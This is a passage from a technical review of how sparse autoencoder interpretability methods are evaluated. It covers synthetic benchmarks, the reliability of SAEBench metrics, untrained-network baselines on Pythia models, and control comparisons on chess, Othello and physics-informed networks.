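- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages the cosine similarities. It measures whether the directions are right.
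- Uniqueness is the number of different features that the latents match best, divided by the number of latents. It falls if several latents track the same feature.
- F1 treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best. Precision is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent is active. F1 is their harmonic mean, so it is high only if both are.

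Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and the best F1, about 0.88, despite reconstructing the data poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs had similar scores, in the middle of the group. Raising L0 improved recall but reduced precision, so no type was both accurate and complete.

For comparison, logistic regression classifiers trained on the true labels, one for each of the 4,096 most common features, had an average F1 of 0.974. The comparison favours the classifiers a little, because each had a threshold tuned to maximise F1, while a latent counts as active whenever its value is above zero. Still, the activations clearly contained information that the SAEs had failed to separate.

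Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAEs on this benchmark. With 20 active latents, the average best similarity was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka, although all four explained at least 77% of the variance. Matryoshka, which came last of the four here, had come first of five in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test. Differences in training are a more plausible cause of this reversal than the slight difference in how the teams define similarity, which is unlikely to reverse a ranking. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted JumpReLU's settings for synthetic data and added a loss term that revives dead latents in each of the Matryoshka SAE's groups. If training is the cause, some of the failures on synthetic data come from the training recipe rather than the type of SAE.

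#### When better reconstruction means worse features

The Matching Pursuit SAE is the clearest case against relying on reconstruction. It explained the most variance of the five types, but its MCC and F1 were poor. It has no separate encoder and selects latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best matches the part of the input not yet explained, like the greedy search in the calculation above.

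Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. As expected, the other SAEs explained less variance as the overlap grew. The Matching Pursuit SAE explained more variance, but its MCC and F1 fell. In a smaller space, some combination of latents is more likely to lie close to any given vector by chance, and a thorough search will find it. Such a search helps if the dictionary is already correct, but during training it also helps a wrong dictionary fit the data.

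Correlated features can also improve reconstruction while making recovery worse. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations, most SAEs explained more variance but their F1 fell slightly, which is consistent with hedging.

#### How much the failures prove

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test. If SAEs fail on data built to match their assumptions, one cannot expect them to succeed on language models. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and how people train them, not the linear representation hypothesis. The results show that SAEs can fail even when the hypothesis is true, but in a language model both the SAEs and the hypothesis could be at fault.

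The failures have also proved fixable. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how one of the benchmark's creators left Anthropic's model Claude to work on the benchmark overnight. By morning, F1 had risen from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional human input, it reached 0.97, the level of the supervised classifiers. Some of the gain came from a dictionary-learning algorithm published in 2010, which Claude found and turned into an encoder. Bart Bussmann gave the same task to a group of Claude agents and reported an F1 of 0.989. The agents' method checks whether removing each active latent would hurt the reconstruction.

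An SAE can therefore detect the features it tracks almost perfectly, at least on this dataset. But both searches used the true F1 as their target, which nobody can compute for a language model. A design chosen for its score on one synthetic dataset may also depend on that dataset's statistics. Even the ranking of the original SAEs was not entirely stable, since the plain ReLU SAE had the best MCC when feature strengths varied widely.

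Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their results do transfer to language models, because the benchmark reproduces several patterns found there. On language models, too, Matryoshka SAEs do well on probing despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit SAEs do the reverse, and SAEs do worse than supervised classifiers. This agreement makes the benchmark more useful for comparing types of SAE, but it is weaker evidence that language models contain features of the kind the benchmark assumes, since the same patterns could have other causes. The researchers note that they could not know the right number of features, the strength of the correlations or the depth of the hierarchy, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include.

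Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a property of real activations that synthetic data can easily leave out. In some networks, a few dimensions have large values that hardly change from input to input. These values push every latent up or down by a constant amount before training begins, and a latent pushed down far enough never activates. The severity depends on the ratio of the average activation vector's length to the spread around it. This ratio is about 15 in AlphaFold3, a protein structure prediction model, where more than 70% of the latents were dead. In Korznikov and colleagues' equal-frequency data, it works out to less than 0.1. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on all the language models they tried, and subtracting the average vector largely solves the problem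 elsewhere. But a test on synthetic data without such an offset would not have revealed the problem.

### Which scores track the truth

Researchers have only indirect scores for judging sparse autoencoders on language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six of these scores, all from the SAEBench test suite. They include auto-interpretability, sparse probing, RAVEL and sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

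The remaining two involve deleting latents. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example to recognise a profession from texts in which profession and gender always go together. The experimenter deletes the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier for each of several professions. The experimenter deletes the N latents that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more its accuracy falls than that of the others.

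#### Noise between reruns

Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, a public one trained on Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents. He changed only the test's random seed, so any variation in the scores is noise. He used this variation to calculate the smallest difference between two SAEs' scores, with one run each, that would be significant at the 95% level. It is about 3.9 times the standard deviation between runs.

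| Score | Average | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, changing the target fact | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.086 |
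| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents deleted | 0.345 | 0.039 |

For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself. RAVEL's combined score varies very little between runs, although its two components vary more. Runs that change the target fact more effectively seem to preserve the other facts less well, so these differences cancel in the average.

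These thresholds apply most directly to the SAE that Chanin tested, as the noise on others differed by up to a factor of about two. They also leave out the variation that comes from training, which Chanin measured by training four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs from three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores clearly distinguished differences between the four designs from chance: four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one or five latents, and RAVEL's combined score. On several others, including ordinary sparse probing with one latent, a different design scored best with each of the three seeds, so a researcher who trained each design only once would have found a winner mostly by luck.

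#### Scores that fall as training continues

Chanin also trained four dissimilar SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, on 1.5 billion tokens and tested them repeatedly during training. With 50 or more latents deleted, TPP and SCR tended to get worse as training continued. SCR fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs even at its standard setting of 10 latents.

Chanin takes the decline in the two scores with more training as a sign that they reflect something other than quality. This assumes that more training improves the latents, but *Sparse but Wrong* showed that this is not always true when L0 is too low. The decline is therefore a reason to doubt the scores, but a comparison with known features is better evidence.

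#### Comparison with known features

For that comparison, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and built artificial versions of the tests. For example, instead of deciding whether a text was about a doctor, a classifier had to detect whether a certain feature, or a combination of two or three features, was present. He then computed the rank correlation between each test score and the SAEs' true MCC. This correlation is 1 if both measures rank the SAEs identically and −1 if the order is reversed.

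Sparse probing did best, with a correlation with MCC between 0.49 and 0.87 at 16 latents, depending on the kind of task. But it could not separate good SAEs from better ones. On single-feature tasks, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An SAE could therefore get a near-perfect probing score even when its directions differed substantially from the true ones.

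At its standard setting, TPP was almost uncorrelated with MCC (−0.03) and strongly negatively correlated with F1 (−0.69). SCR's correlation with MCC was 0.65 with 10 latents deleted but −0.64 with 500 deleted, where better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin also tested a perfect SAE, whose latents were the 4,096 most common true features with exactly the right values. Even at SCR's standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. SCR's correlation with the truth also ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 when he changed how often or how strongly the synthetic features occurred, although each variant used only five trained SAEs. He recommends against using either test.

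Reconstruction scores separated SAEs more clearly than any other score. Chanin's audit rates their validity as high and recommends reporting them by default. This is hard to reconcile with SynthSAEBench, where the SAE that explained the most variance was among the worst at finding features. Reconstruction scores can therefore be precise and repeatable but still rank SAEs in the wrong order.

The synthetic comparison could not include auto-interpretability, which needs text to describe, or RAVEL, which needs a language model to edit. Chanin tested them on a real SAE by shuffling its decoder directions among the latents. Each latent still responded to the same inputs but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. RAVEL's combined score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. The auto-interpretability score stayed at 0.790, and the scores for both kinds of probing were unchanged within the noise.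 Auto-interpretability and probing scores depend only on when latents are active, so a high score on any of them is not evidence that the decoder directions are right.

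## Dictionaries trained on untrained language models

Chanin shuffled a dictionary's decoder directions, which damaged the dictionary but left the language model intact. Researchers can also do the reverse by training an SAE in the usual way on a network with random weights. This is the null model for the learning claim, that the labelled structure comes from training. If latents from a random network score as well as latents from a trained one, a high score is not evidence for that claim.

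### A precedent from image classifiers

The idea comes from work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared such maps before and after destroying what a network had learned. One test replaced the network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back. Another trained a new network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A method that explains what a network has learned should produce different maps afterwards. For example, if a map stays the same when a network is retrained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it does not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

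Plain gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signed values in its maps stopped correlating with the original values almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible, so a person judging by eye could have missed the change.

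Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, an image-processing technique that uses no network or training data. Its output looked much like the maps from the methods that failed. Structure in the data was enough to produce a convincing picture, as with the filters that Olshausen and Field learned from photographs.

### Objections to random networks as a baseline

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, later accepted the principle but questioned whether a random network is always a fair comparison. They argued that the choice of task can decide the outcome. In a standard image of a handwritten digit, for example, the digit is the only object. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for any random network that represents its input reasonably well might do the same. The two maps can therefore agree even if the method is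 sensitive to the weights.

To remove this ambiguity, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks for which they knew the correct map. In one, they pasted together photographs of, say, an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object from a fixed list that included espressos but not baboons. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for a random network and only the espresso for the trained one. The method, which had failed the original test, therefore passed this one, as did plain gradients. Yona and Greenfeld still held that a method insensitive to the network is useless for explaining it, but they argued that the test, done carefully, is too easy to help anyone choose between methods.

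Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, pointed out that randomising weights may leave much of a network's behaviour unchanged. If the early layers ignore the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it, trained or random, so an accurate map should leave the lake dark in both cases. They also randomised single layers of an image network with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, and found that the network's scores for the 1,000 possible classes still correlated with the original scores. Finally, they showed that a method can do well on the test just by being noisy, since two maps of pure noise do not resemble each other.

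Both objections also apply to language models. Text contains many regularities that a trained and an untrained network might both reflect, much as both kinds of image network might highlight a lone digit. Language models also have skip connections, since each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. Even if every weight is random, the later layers still receive a copy of what entered the first. An SAE that finds this information in a random network has described that network correctly, but its high score makes it harder to infer from such scores that a network has learned something.

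The SAE version of the test also makes a different comparison. Adebayo and colleagues compared two maps of the same image, so a match meant that the method's output had not changed. With SAEs, researchers compare the average scores of two sets of latents, which can match even if the two dictionaries have no latents in common.

### The experiment on Pythia models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the test on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at many depths, using 100 million tokens of text for each. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream had dimensions, and 32 latents were active at a time.

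They compared five versions of each model. The versions differ partly in their embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer.

- *Trained* is the ordinary model.
- *Random, including embeddings* has new weights throughout. The researchers drew them from normal distributions with the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrices they replaced.
- *Random, excluding embeddings* has new weights of the same kind but keeps the trained embeddings, along with the matrix that turns the final activations into predictions.
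- *Step 0* has the weights with which Pythia's developers began training.
- *Control* has trained weights but receives fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding. A word that occurs twice enters the network as two unrelated vectors.

For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 latents and scored them using fuzzing. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, writes a description of the latent. It then reads passages in which some tokens are marked, and uses the description to judge whether the latent is active on those tokens. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the judge rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1.

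Trained and random networks had similar scores in many settings, while the control scored close to chance. For Pythia-6.9B, Heap and colleagues published individual scores for 16 latents from each version, two from each of eight layers. These scores average 0.85 for the trained model, 0.87 for both versions with redrawn weights, 0.84 for step 0 and 0.49 for the control. Sixteen latents per version are too few to rank the first four versions, but enough to distinguish them from the control.

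Reconstruction quality, measured by explained variance, was also broadly similar for trained and random networks and often far lower for the control. On some measures, the networks with redrawn weights resembled the trained model more closely than the step 0 network did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because the redrawn weights match the scale of the trained ones, which can differ greatly from the scale before training.

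The results were similar for SAEs with 16 to 128 times as many latents as dimensions, and for some trained on a billion tokens. The researchers also trained deliberately poor SAEs on Pythia-1B, with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time. These explained clearly less of the variance, but their latents had about the same auto-interpretability scores as the others. So the scores failed to distinguish good SAEs from poor ones, just as they failed to distinguish trained networks from random ones.

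Scores rose with model size for every version except the control, and the trends across layers were less regular in small models. In the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, scores generally fell with depth, but in Pythia-1B there was no overall decline.

#### Two limits of the comparison

The comparison between trained and random networks has to leave out a common measure called loss recovered. This is the share of the damage from deleting a layer's activations that one avoids by substituting the SAE's reconstruction. Deletion makes a trained model's predictions much worse, but a random network predicts badly whatever its activations are. Suppose a random network's loss is 11.00 normally, 11.01 with the activations deleted and 11.02 with the reconstruction. The loss recovered is then −100%. If the reconstruction gave 11.00 instead, it would be 100%. Such tiny differences are not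 informative about the SAE, so Heap and colleagues treat the measure as meaningful only for the trained model. But it is their only measure that involves the network's predictions, so the scores they could compare all ignore what the network does with its activations.

The control is also easy to outscore. It has trained weights, so it is not a null model for training, but it has no information about the text, so no description of the text can predict when a latent is active. The control does show that a high score is not automatic. Random networks resemble trained networks more than they resemble the control, but this means only that random and trained networks both carry information about their input. Comparing trained and random networks directly is more relevant, and their average scores hardly differ.

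### Why a random network yields good labels

The most likely explanation is that a random network preserves each token's identity. It looks up the same embedding every time the token "papers" occurs, and the residual stream carries this vector forward. The random attention layers mix in vectors from the preceding tokens, and the random MLP layers apply a fixed function to the result. The activations for "papers" therefore vary with context but remain more similar to each other than to those for most other tokens. An SAE can reconstruct them with few active latents by assigning a latent to that token. A reader given the description "fires on the word *papers*" can then predict the latent's activity almost perfectly.

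The SAEs for Pythia-6.9B had plenty of latents for this. The model has 4,096 dimensions, so an SAE with 64 times as many latents has about 262,000, or roughly five for each of the 50,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, which gives about 33,000 latents, fewer than one per token. This may partly explain why scores rose with model size even for random networks. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that latents in smaller SAEs each have to cover more of the input and are harder to describe.

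The published examples fit this account, since the latents track spelling regardless of meaning. In the step 0 version of Pythia-6.9B, a latent in layer 12 responds to "trainers", whether the word refers to tennis coaches, running shoes or equipment for practising a task. A latent in layer 20 of a network with fully random weights responds to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. In layer 28 of another random network, a latent for the ampersand scores a perfect 1.000.

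A few examples also cast doubt on the scores of individual latents. One latent from a random network responds to the letters "cou" in all the examples shown, including "couple" and the French *parcourez*. Llama described it as responding to polite expressions of gratitude, yet this description scored 0.946. The reason is unclear, although Llama may have seen different examples from the published ones. In layer 28 of the trained model, all five examples for one latent concern Procter & Gamble, which a person would probably notice. Llama described this latent as responding to fragments of words, and the description scored 0.713, so a low score can result from a poor description of a latent with a clear pattern.

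### Toy models of preserved and added structure

Token identity explains why the labels work, but not why sparse reconstruction works so well on a random network's activations. According to Heap and colleagues, text may already have sparse, superposed structure that a random network preserves, or the random network may add such structure.

Preservation is easy to prove for a single linear layer. Suppose that the input again has the form x = Df + noise, and that the layer multiplies it by a random matrix W. The output is

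Wx = (WD)f + W · noise

The layer changes the feature directions from the columns of D to the columns of WD but leaves the sparse feature strengths f unchanged. An SAE that could find the features in the input can therefore, in principle, find them in the output too, even though the layer is untrained.

Real layers are not linear, so the researchers also passed data with three sparse features in two dimensions through a random two-layer MLP. When plotted, the original points form arms along the feature directions. After the MLP, the arms were still there and fewer points lay between them, which suggests that the network had made the data look sparser.

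For a larger test, they used Conjecture's recipe for synthetic data, with 512 features in 256 dimensions and about five features present at a time. They trained SAEs on these data and on Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance, both before and after passing them through a random MLP. Before the MLP, the SAEs needed far fewer active latents to reconstruct the synthetic data than to reconstruct the noise. After it, the difference was small, and the outputs were fairly easy to reconstruct sparsely whatever the input. Word vectors were only somewhat easier to reconstruct than matching noise, and both became easier after a random MLP.

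These experiments make both explanations plausible, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more in a random transformer. The toy MLPs have no attention layers or residual stream. The measure is also indirect, because nobody knows the true features of the MLP's output. The researchers treated accurate reconstruction from few latents as a sign of superposition, but a greedy search through a large enough dictionary of random directions can reconstruct even noise quite well. The outputs might therefore be easy to compress without containing features in any useful sense.

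If random layers do add sparse structure, some of what an SAE finds would come from the architecture rather than from training or the text.

### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues suspected that the latents from trained and random networks differed in ways that the average scores missed. They therefore measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. Take the passages on which a latent is most active, and let pₜ be the share of its total activation that falls on token t. The entropy is

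H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Suppose a latent has a total activation of 40 over its top passages. If it detects a single token, such as "papers", all 40 fall on that token and the entropy is 0. If 30 fall on "papers" and 10 on "documents", the entropy is 0.81 bits. A latent for a topic such as death has a higher entropy because its activation is spread over several tokens. If 10 fall on each of "funeral", "widow", "grave" and "mourning", the entropy is 2 bits.

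In the trained models, average entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties of the text. In the random networks, it tended to be lower and did not rise. The following averages are for the 16 published latents from each version of Pythia-6.9B. These entropies seem to be on a different scale from the bits in the example, so only comparisons between them are meaningful.

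| Version | AUROC, layers 0–12 | AUROC, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Random, excluding embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Random, including embeddings | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In the later layers, the trained model's latents had about seven times the entropy of those from the networks with redrawn weights, and a lower average score. Heap and colleagues also saw this decline in the trained model's score in the full samples of 100 latents. A latent that responds to a theme is harder to describe than one that responds to a single word. Someone who used the average score to choose between these networks could prefer the random one because its latents are simpler.

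But entropy cannot replace the score. In the later layers, average entropy was the same for the control as for the trained model, because the control's latents responded to scattered tokens that had nothing in common. Only the scores differed, at 0.47 for the control and 0.79 for the trained model. Heap and colleagues found that latents with higher entropy tended to have lower scores in the random networks. This relationship was weaker in the trained model, where some latents had both high entropy and high scores. For example, a latent in layer 20 responds to parts of film stars' surnames, such as Dunham and Jolie, with an entropy of 0.639 and a score of 0.900. Such latents are better evidence of learning than the average score, since recognising one word is not enough to produce them.

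Low entropy is not evidence against learning either. Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents in one dictionary that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical writing. All of them would have entropy near zero, although telling the contexts apart takes more than recognising the word. Heap and colleagues call their measure preliminary and say it does not measure abstractness directly. The measure can show that trained and random networks yield different latents, but not how many latents depend on training.

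### The comparison on a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2023 and concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens does alone. Their detailed findings largely agree with the Pythia results, although this conclusion seems to contradict them.

They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer transformer, which preserved the individual weights but destroyed their arrangement, and trained an SAE on the MLP activations. Many of the latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find interpretations of these that made much sense. They based their conclusion on this inspection of the latents.

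On the auto-interpretability test, the random network had the higher median score. Bricken and colleagues traced this to single-token latents, which they defined as those where the same token had the largest activation in all 20 of the latent's strongest examples. The random network had more of these latents than the trained one, and they were trivial to describe because they responded to the same token even when only weakly active. Among the remaining latents, the trained network's scored higher, and the random network's scored about as poorly as ordinary neurons. The median thus combined two very different groups of latents, much as in the later Pythia experiment.

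The trained network did better when the test involved the output. On the test of which next tokens a latent makes more likely, median accuracy was 74% for the trained network and 50%, or chance, for the random one. The trained network's latents also did better in the human ratings, partly because the ratings included credit for effects on the output that matched the description.

A random network predictably fails the output test because its output weights are random, so nothing makes a latent for "file" promote words that tend to follow "file". The test is useful for the learning claim because a network can't pass it just by preserving token identity. The result does not establish the unit claim, since many ways of dividing up a trained network's activations might have sensible effects on its output.

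### How the claim narrowed

Heap and colleagues first published their results in January 2025 as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, the title Korznikov and colleagues cite. That version suggested that SAEs give limited insight into the computational structure a model has learned. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026 under the title *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

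The new title places the problem in the metrics rather than the SAEs, which fits the evidence better because the experiments compared scores, and the entropy results showed that similar scores came from different latents. In the January 2026 version, Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that SAEs capture nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. They limit the main result to "certain conditions" and recommend that researchers routinely report scores for both a random network and a trained one.

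A high average auto-interpretability score or good reconstruction does not show that a dictionary's latents reflect learned computation. In one of the founding results, for example, Cunningham and colleagues compared their latents only with other directions in the same trained network. Their scores therefore support the structure claim but do not show whether the structure came from training. The structure claim still holds, because a random network's activations also contain sparse structure that people can label.

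Results that token identity cannot explain are also still evidence of learning. The texts and photographs that activate the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet have little in common except the bridge, and a random network would not be expected to give them similar activations. This is good evidence that the latent's response to the bridge comes from training, but Templeton and colleagues chose it as a striking example, so it doesn't show how many of the millions of other latents also depend on training. Researchers can estimate such proportions more easily for networks trained on chess or physics, where they know in advance many of the variables a network would be expected to learn.

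## Untrained controls in board games and physics

For a language model, researchers must describe each latent before they can score it, and a description of a single word can score as well as a description of a theme. In chess or fluid dynamics, they can choose a variable first, compute its exact value for every input, and check whether any latent tracks it. Repeating the check on an untrained network gives the score that the data and architecture produce before the network learns anything.

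### Chess and Othello

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied two transformers trained only to continue lists of moves, one in chess and the other in Othello, where players capture discs by trapping them between their own. The chess network learned from 16 million human games, and the Othello network from 20 million games of random legal moves. Neither network received the board as input, so any information about the position had to come from the moves.

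*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used linear probes, which are linear models fitted to labelled activations, to read the Othello board from such a network. One of its baselines was a randomly initialised network. Karvonen and colleagues later applied the same control to SAEs, which they trained on the activations after the sixth of eight layers. They looked for latents that match facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 such facts (12 types of piece on 64 squares) and Othello has 128.

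Coverage measures how well single latents match single facts. For each fact, the researchers find the latent that detects it with the highest F1 score, then average these scores over all facts. A latent counts as active when its value exceeds a set fraction of its maximum.

Board reconstruction measures whether the latents together reveal the position. For each latent, the researchers use 1,000 games to list the facts that are true at least 95% of the time when it is active. On 1,000 other games, they predict those facts whenever the latent is active, and compute F1 for each board. A latent for "white pawn on e4 and white knight on f3" predicts both facts reliably but is inactive on boards with only one of the two, so it helps reconstruction more than coverage.

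The best scores in each group were:

| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs could reconstruct almost nothing from the random networks. The difference between trained and random networks is much clearer here than in the Pythia models, and it is strong evidence for the learning claim in these two cases. The linear probes did better than the SAEs, so the SAEs missed some of what the trained networks represent.

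The result depends on which facts are tested. Karvonen and colleagues left out chess pieces on their starting squares, because early in a game the number of moves played is enough to place most pieces. An SAE on the chess network's first layer, which contains very little information about the board, scored 0.52 for reconstruction with these pieces included and 0.01 without them.

The researchers also tested facts that matter for strategy and legal moves. On some of these, the random chess network did nearly as well as the trained one:

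| Fact about the player to move | Reconstruction, trained | Reconstruction, random |
|---|---|---|
| Has a queen | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| May still castle | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Can capture en passant | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Has a fork | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Whether a player still has a queen depends largely on how far the game has progressed, and castling appears in the move list as a distinctive string of characters. A random network preserves information about both, so a score of 0.97 for the queen is hardly evidence of learning, although it would look impressive without the control. Even the perfect score for check is weaker evidence than it seems, because chess notation marks a check with a plus sign and the trained network only needs to retain that recent character. En passant is better evidence because the rule depends on where two pawns stand and on the move just played.

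Coverage can also be high for a common fact that no latent detects. The best latent for whether the player could give check had an F1 of 0.54 in the trained network and 0.52 in the random one. A latent that is active on every board would also reach 0.52 if the player could give check on 35% of boards.

### Why text gives a different result

Heap and colleagues discuss this study in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* and attribute the contrast to the data. In language, a concept such as "serendipitous" is rare, and they expect this sparsity to correspond to meaning. An SAE can then find meaningful latents in any network that preserves the sparsity of its input. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork, where a knight attacks two pieces at once, is not necessarily rare.

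The scoring may matter as much as the data. A latent in the random chess network that responds to the letter N would have an excellent auto-interpretability score but add nothing to board reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues found many such surface-level latents even in their trained networks. A random language model might also fail if researchers tested for a variable that a model can compute only by combining many words. The chess and Pythia studies differed in both data and scoring, so they can't show which matters more.

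A low reconstruction score can also result from the choice of SAE. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) compared eight types of SAE on an Othello network, all with about 180 to 260 active latents. Their board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, although a linear probe classified more than 99% of squares correctly. Comparing trained and untrained networks is therefore fair only if both get the same choice of SAEs, as in Karvonen and colleagues' study.

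### Networks that solve equations

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, ran a similar comparison on physics-informed neural networks (PINNs). A PINN takes a position x and a time t and outputs a physical quantity at that point, such as the velocity of a fluid. Its training penalises violations of a known equation and of the starting and boundary conditions, so it needs no solved examples. One of the 12 equations in the study is Burgers' equation, in which a smooth wave can steepen into a shock:

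uₜ + u uₓ = ν uₓₓ

The subscripts stand for derivatives. The advection term u uₓ describes how the flow carries itself along, and the diffusion term ν uₓₓ describes how viscosity smooths the flow.

The researchers trained three PINNs for each equation, each with five hidden layers of 128 units, and fitted SAEs with 512 latents. They then correlated the latents with quantities such as the steepness of the solution and the separate terms of the equation. They computed these quantities from independent reference solutions rather than from the PINN's output. The output is a linear function of the last hidden layer, so anything computed from it would correlate with that layer whatever the network had learned.

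#### Choosing the null

For each equation, Patil and colleagues used five untrained PINNs and 15 or 18 PINNs trained on other equations as the null model. They put all of these networks through the same analysis, including SAE training. A correlation or probe score counts only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the null networks' values. Including PINNs trained on other equations helps exclude structure that any trained PINN would develop.

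A more common null is to shuffle the concept's values across the grid and recompute the correlation, but this is useless for smooth quantities. The researchers measured correlations on 4,000 held-out points. A shuffled quantity behaves like 4,000 independent values, so its chance correlation is typically around 1/√4,000, or 0.016. Two smooth fields can correlate far more strongly by chance, for example because both peak in the middle. Every concept in the study passed the shuffling test easily. In the PINN for the heat equation, the latent that best tracked the solution's curvature had a correlation of 0.80, about 50 times the typical chance value after shuffling. But the threshold from the null networks was 0.84, so this latent was no evidence of learning.

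Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse probes and murky physics*, ran into this difficulty with Walrus, a model of fluids and plasmas with 1.3 billion parameters. They compared 22,528 latents with enstrophy, a measure of how much a fluid is swirling, over the course of one simulation. The best latent had a rank correlation of 0.85, against a threshold of 0.30 from shuffled values. But about 10% of all latents exceeded the threshold, and Rosenfeld and Sonnewald concluded that correlation with enstrophy was not enough to identify the latents that matter. Shuffling the time steps removes any gradual trend, so a latent that only drifts upwards during the simulation could exceed the threshold.

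#### What survived

Patil and colleagues tested 25 concepts on the six equations they had used to develop their method. The best latent beat the null networks for 13 concepts, and a linear probe on the whole layer beat them for 16. No latent beat the null networks on any of the three concepts for the heat equation, although the PINN solved that equation to within 0.1%. The equation's solution is so smooth that any network of this shape can represent it.

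Beating the null networks does not always mean much, either. Four of the 13 successes come from a PINN that failed to solve its equation. Three of these are correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.2, which passed because the null values were even lower. The fourth is a correlation of 0.94 between a latent and a coordinate that combines position and time, but the latent tracked time alone.

The terms of the equations gave clearer results. In the last layer of the Burgers PINN, a probe recovered the diffusion term with an R² (the share of variance it predicts) of 0.66, against a null threshold of 0.07. Across several equations, probes beat the null in 11 of 15 such comparisons, although a few of these were near-ties in which both scores were close to the maximum.

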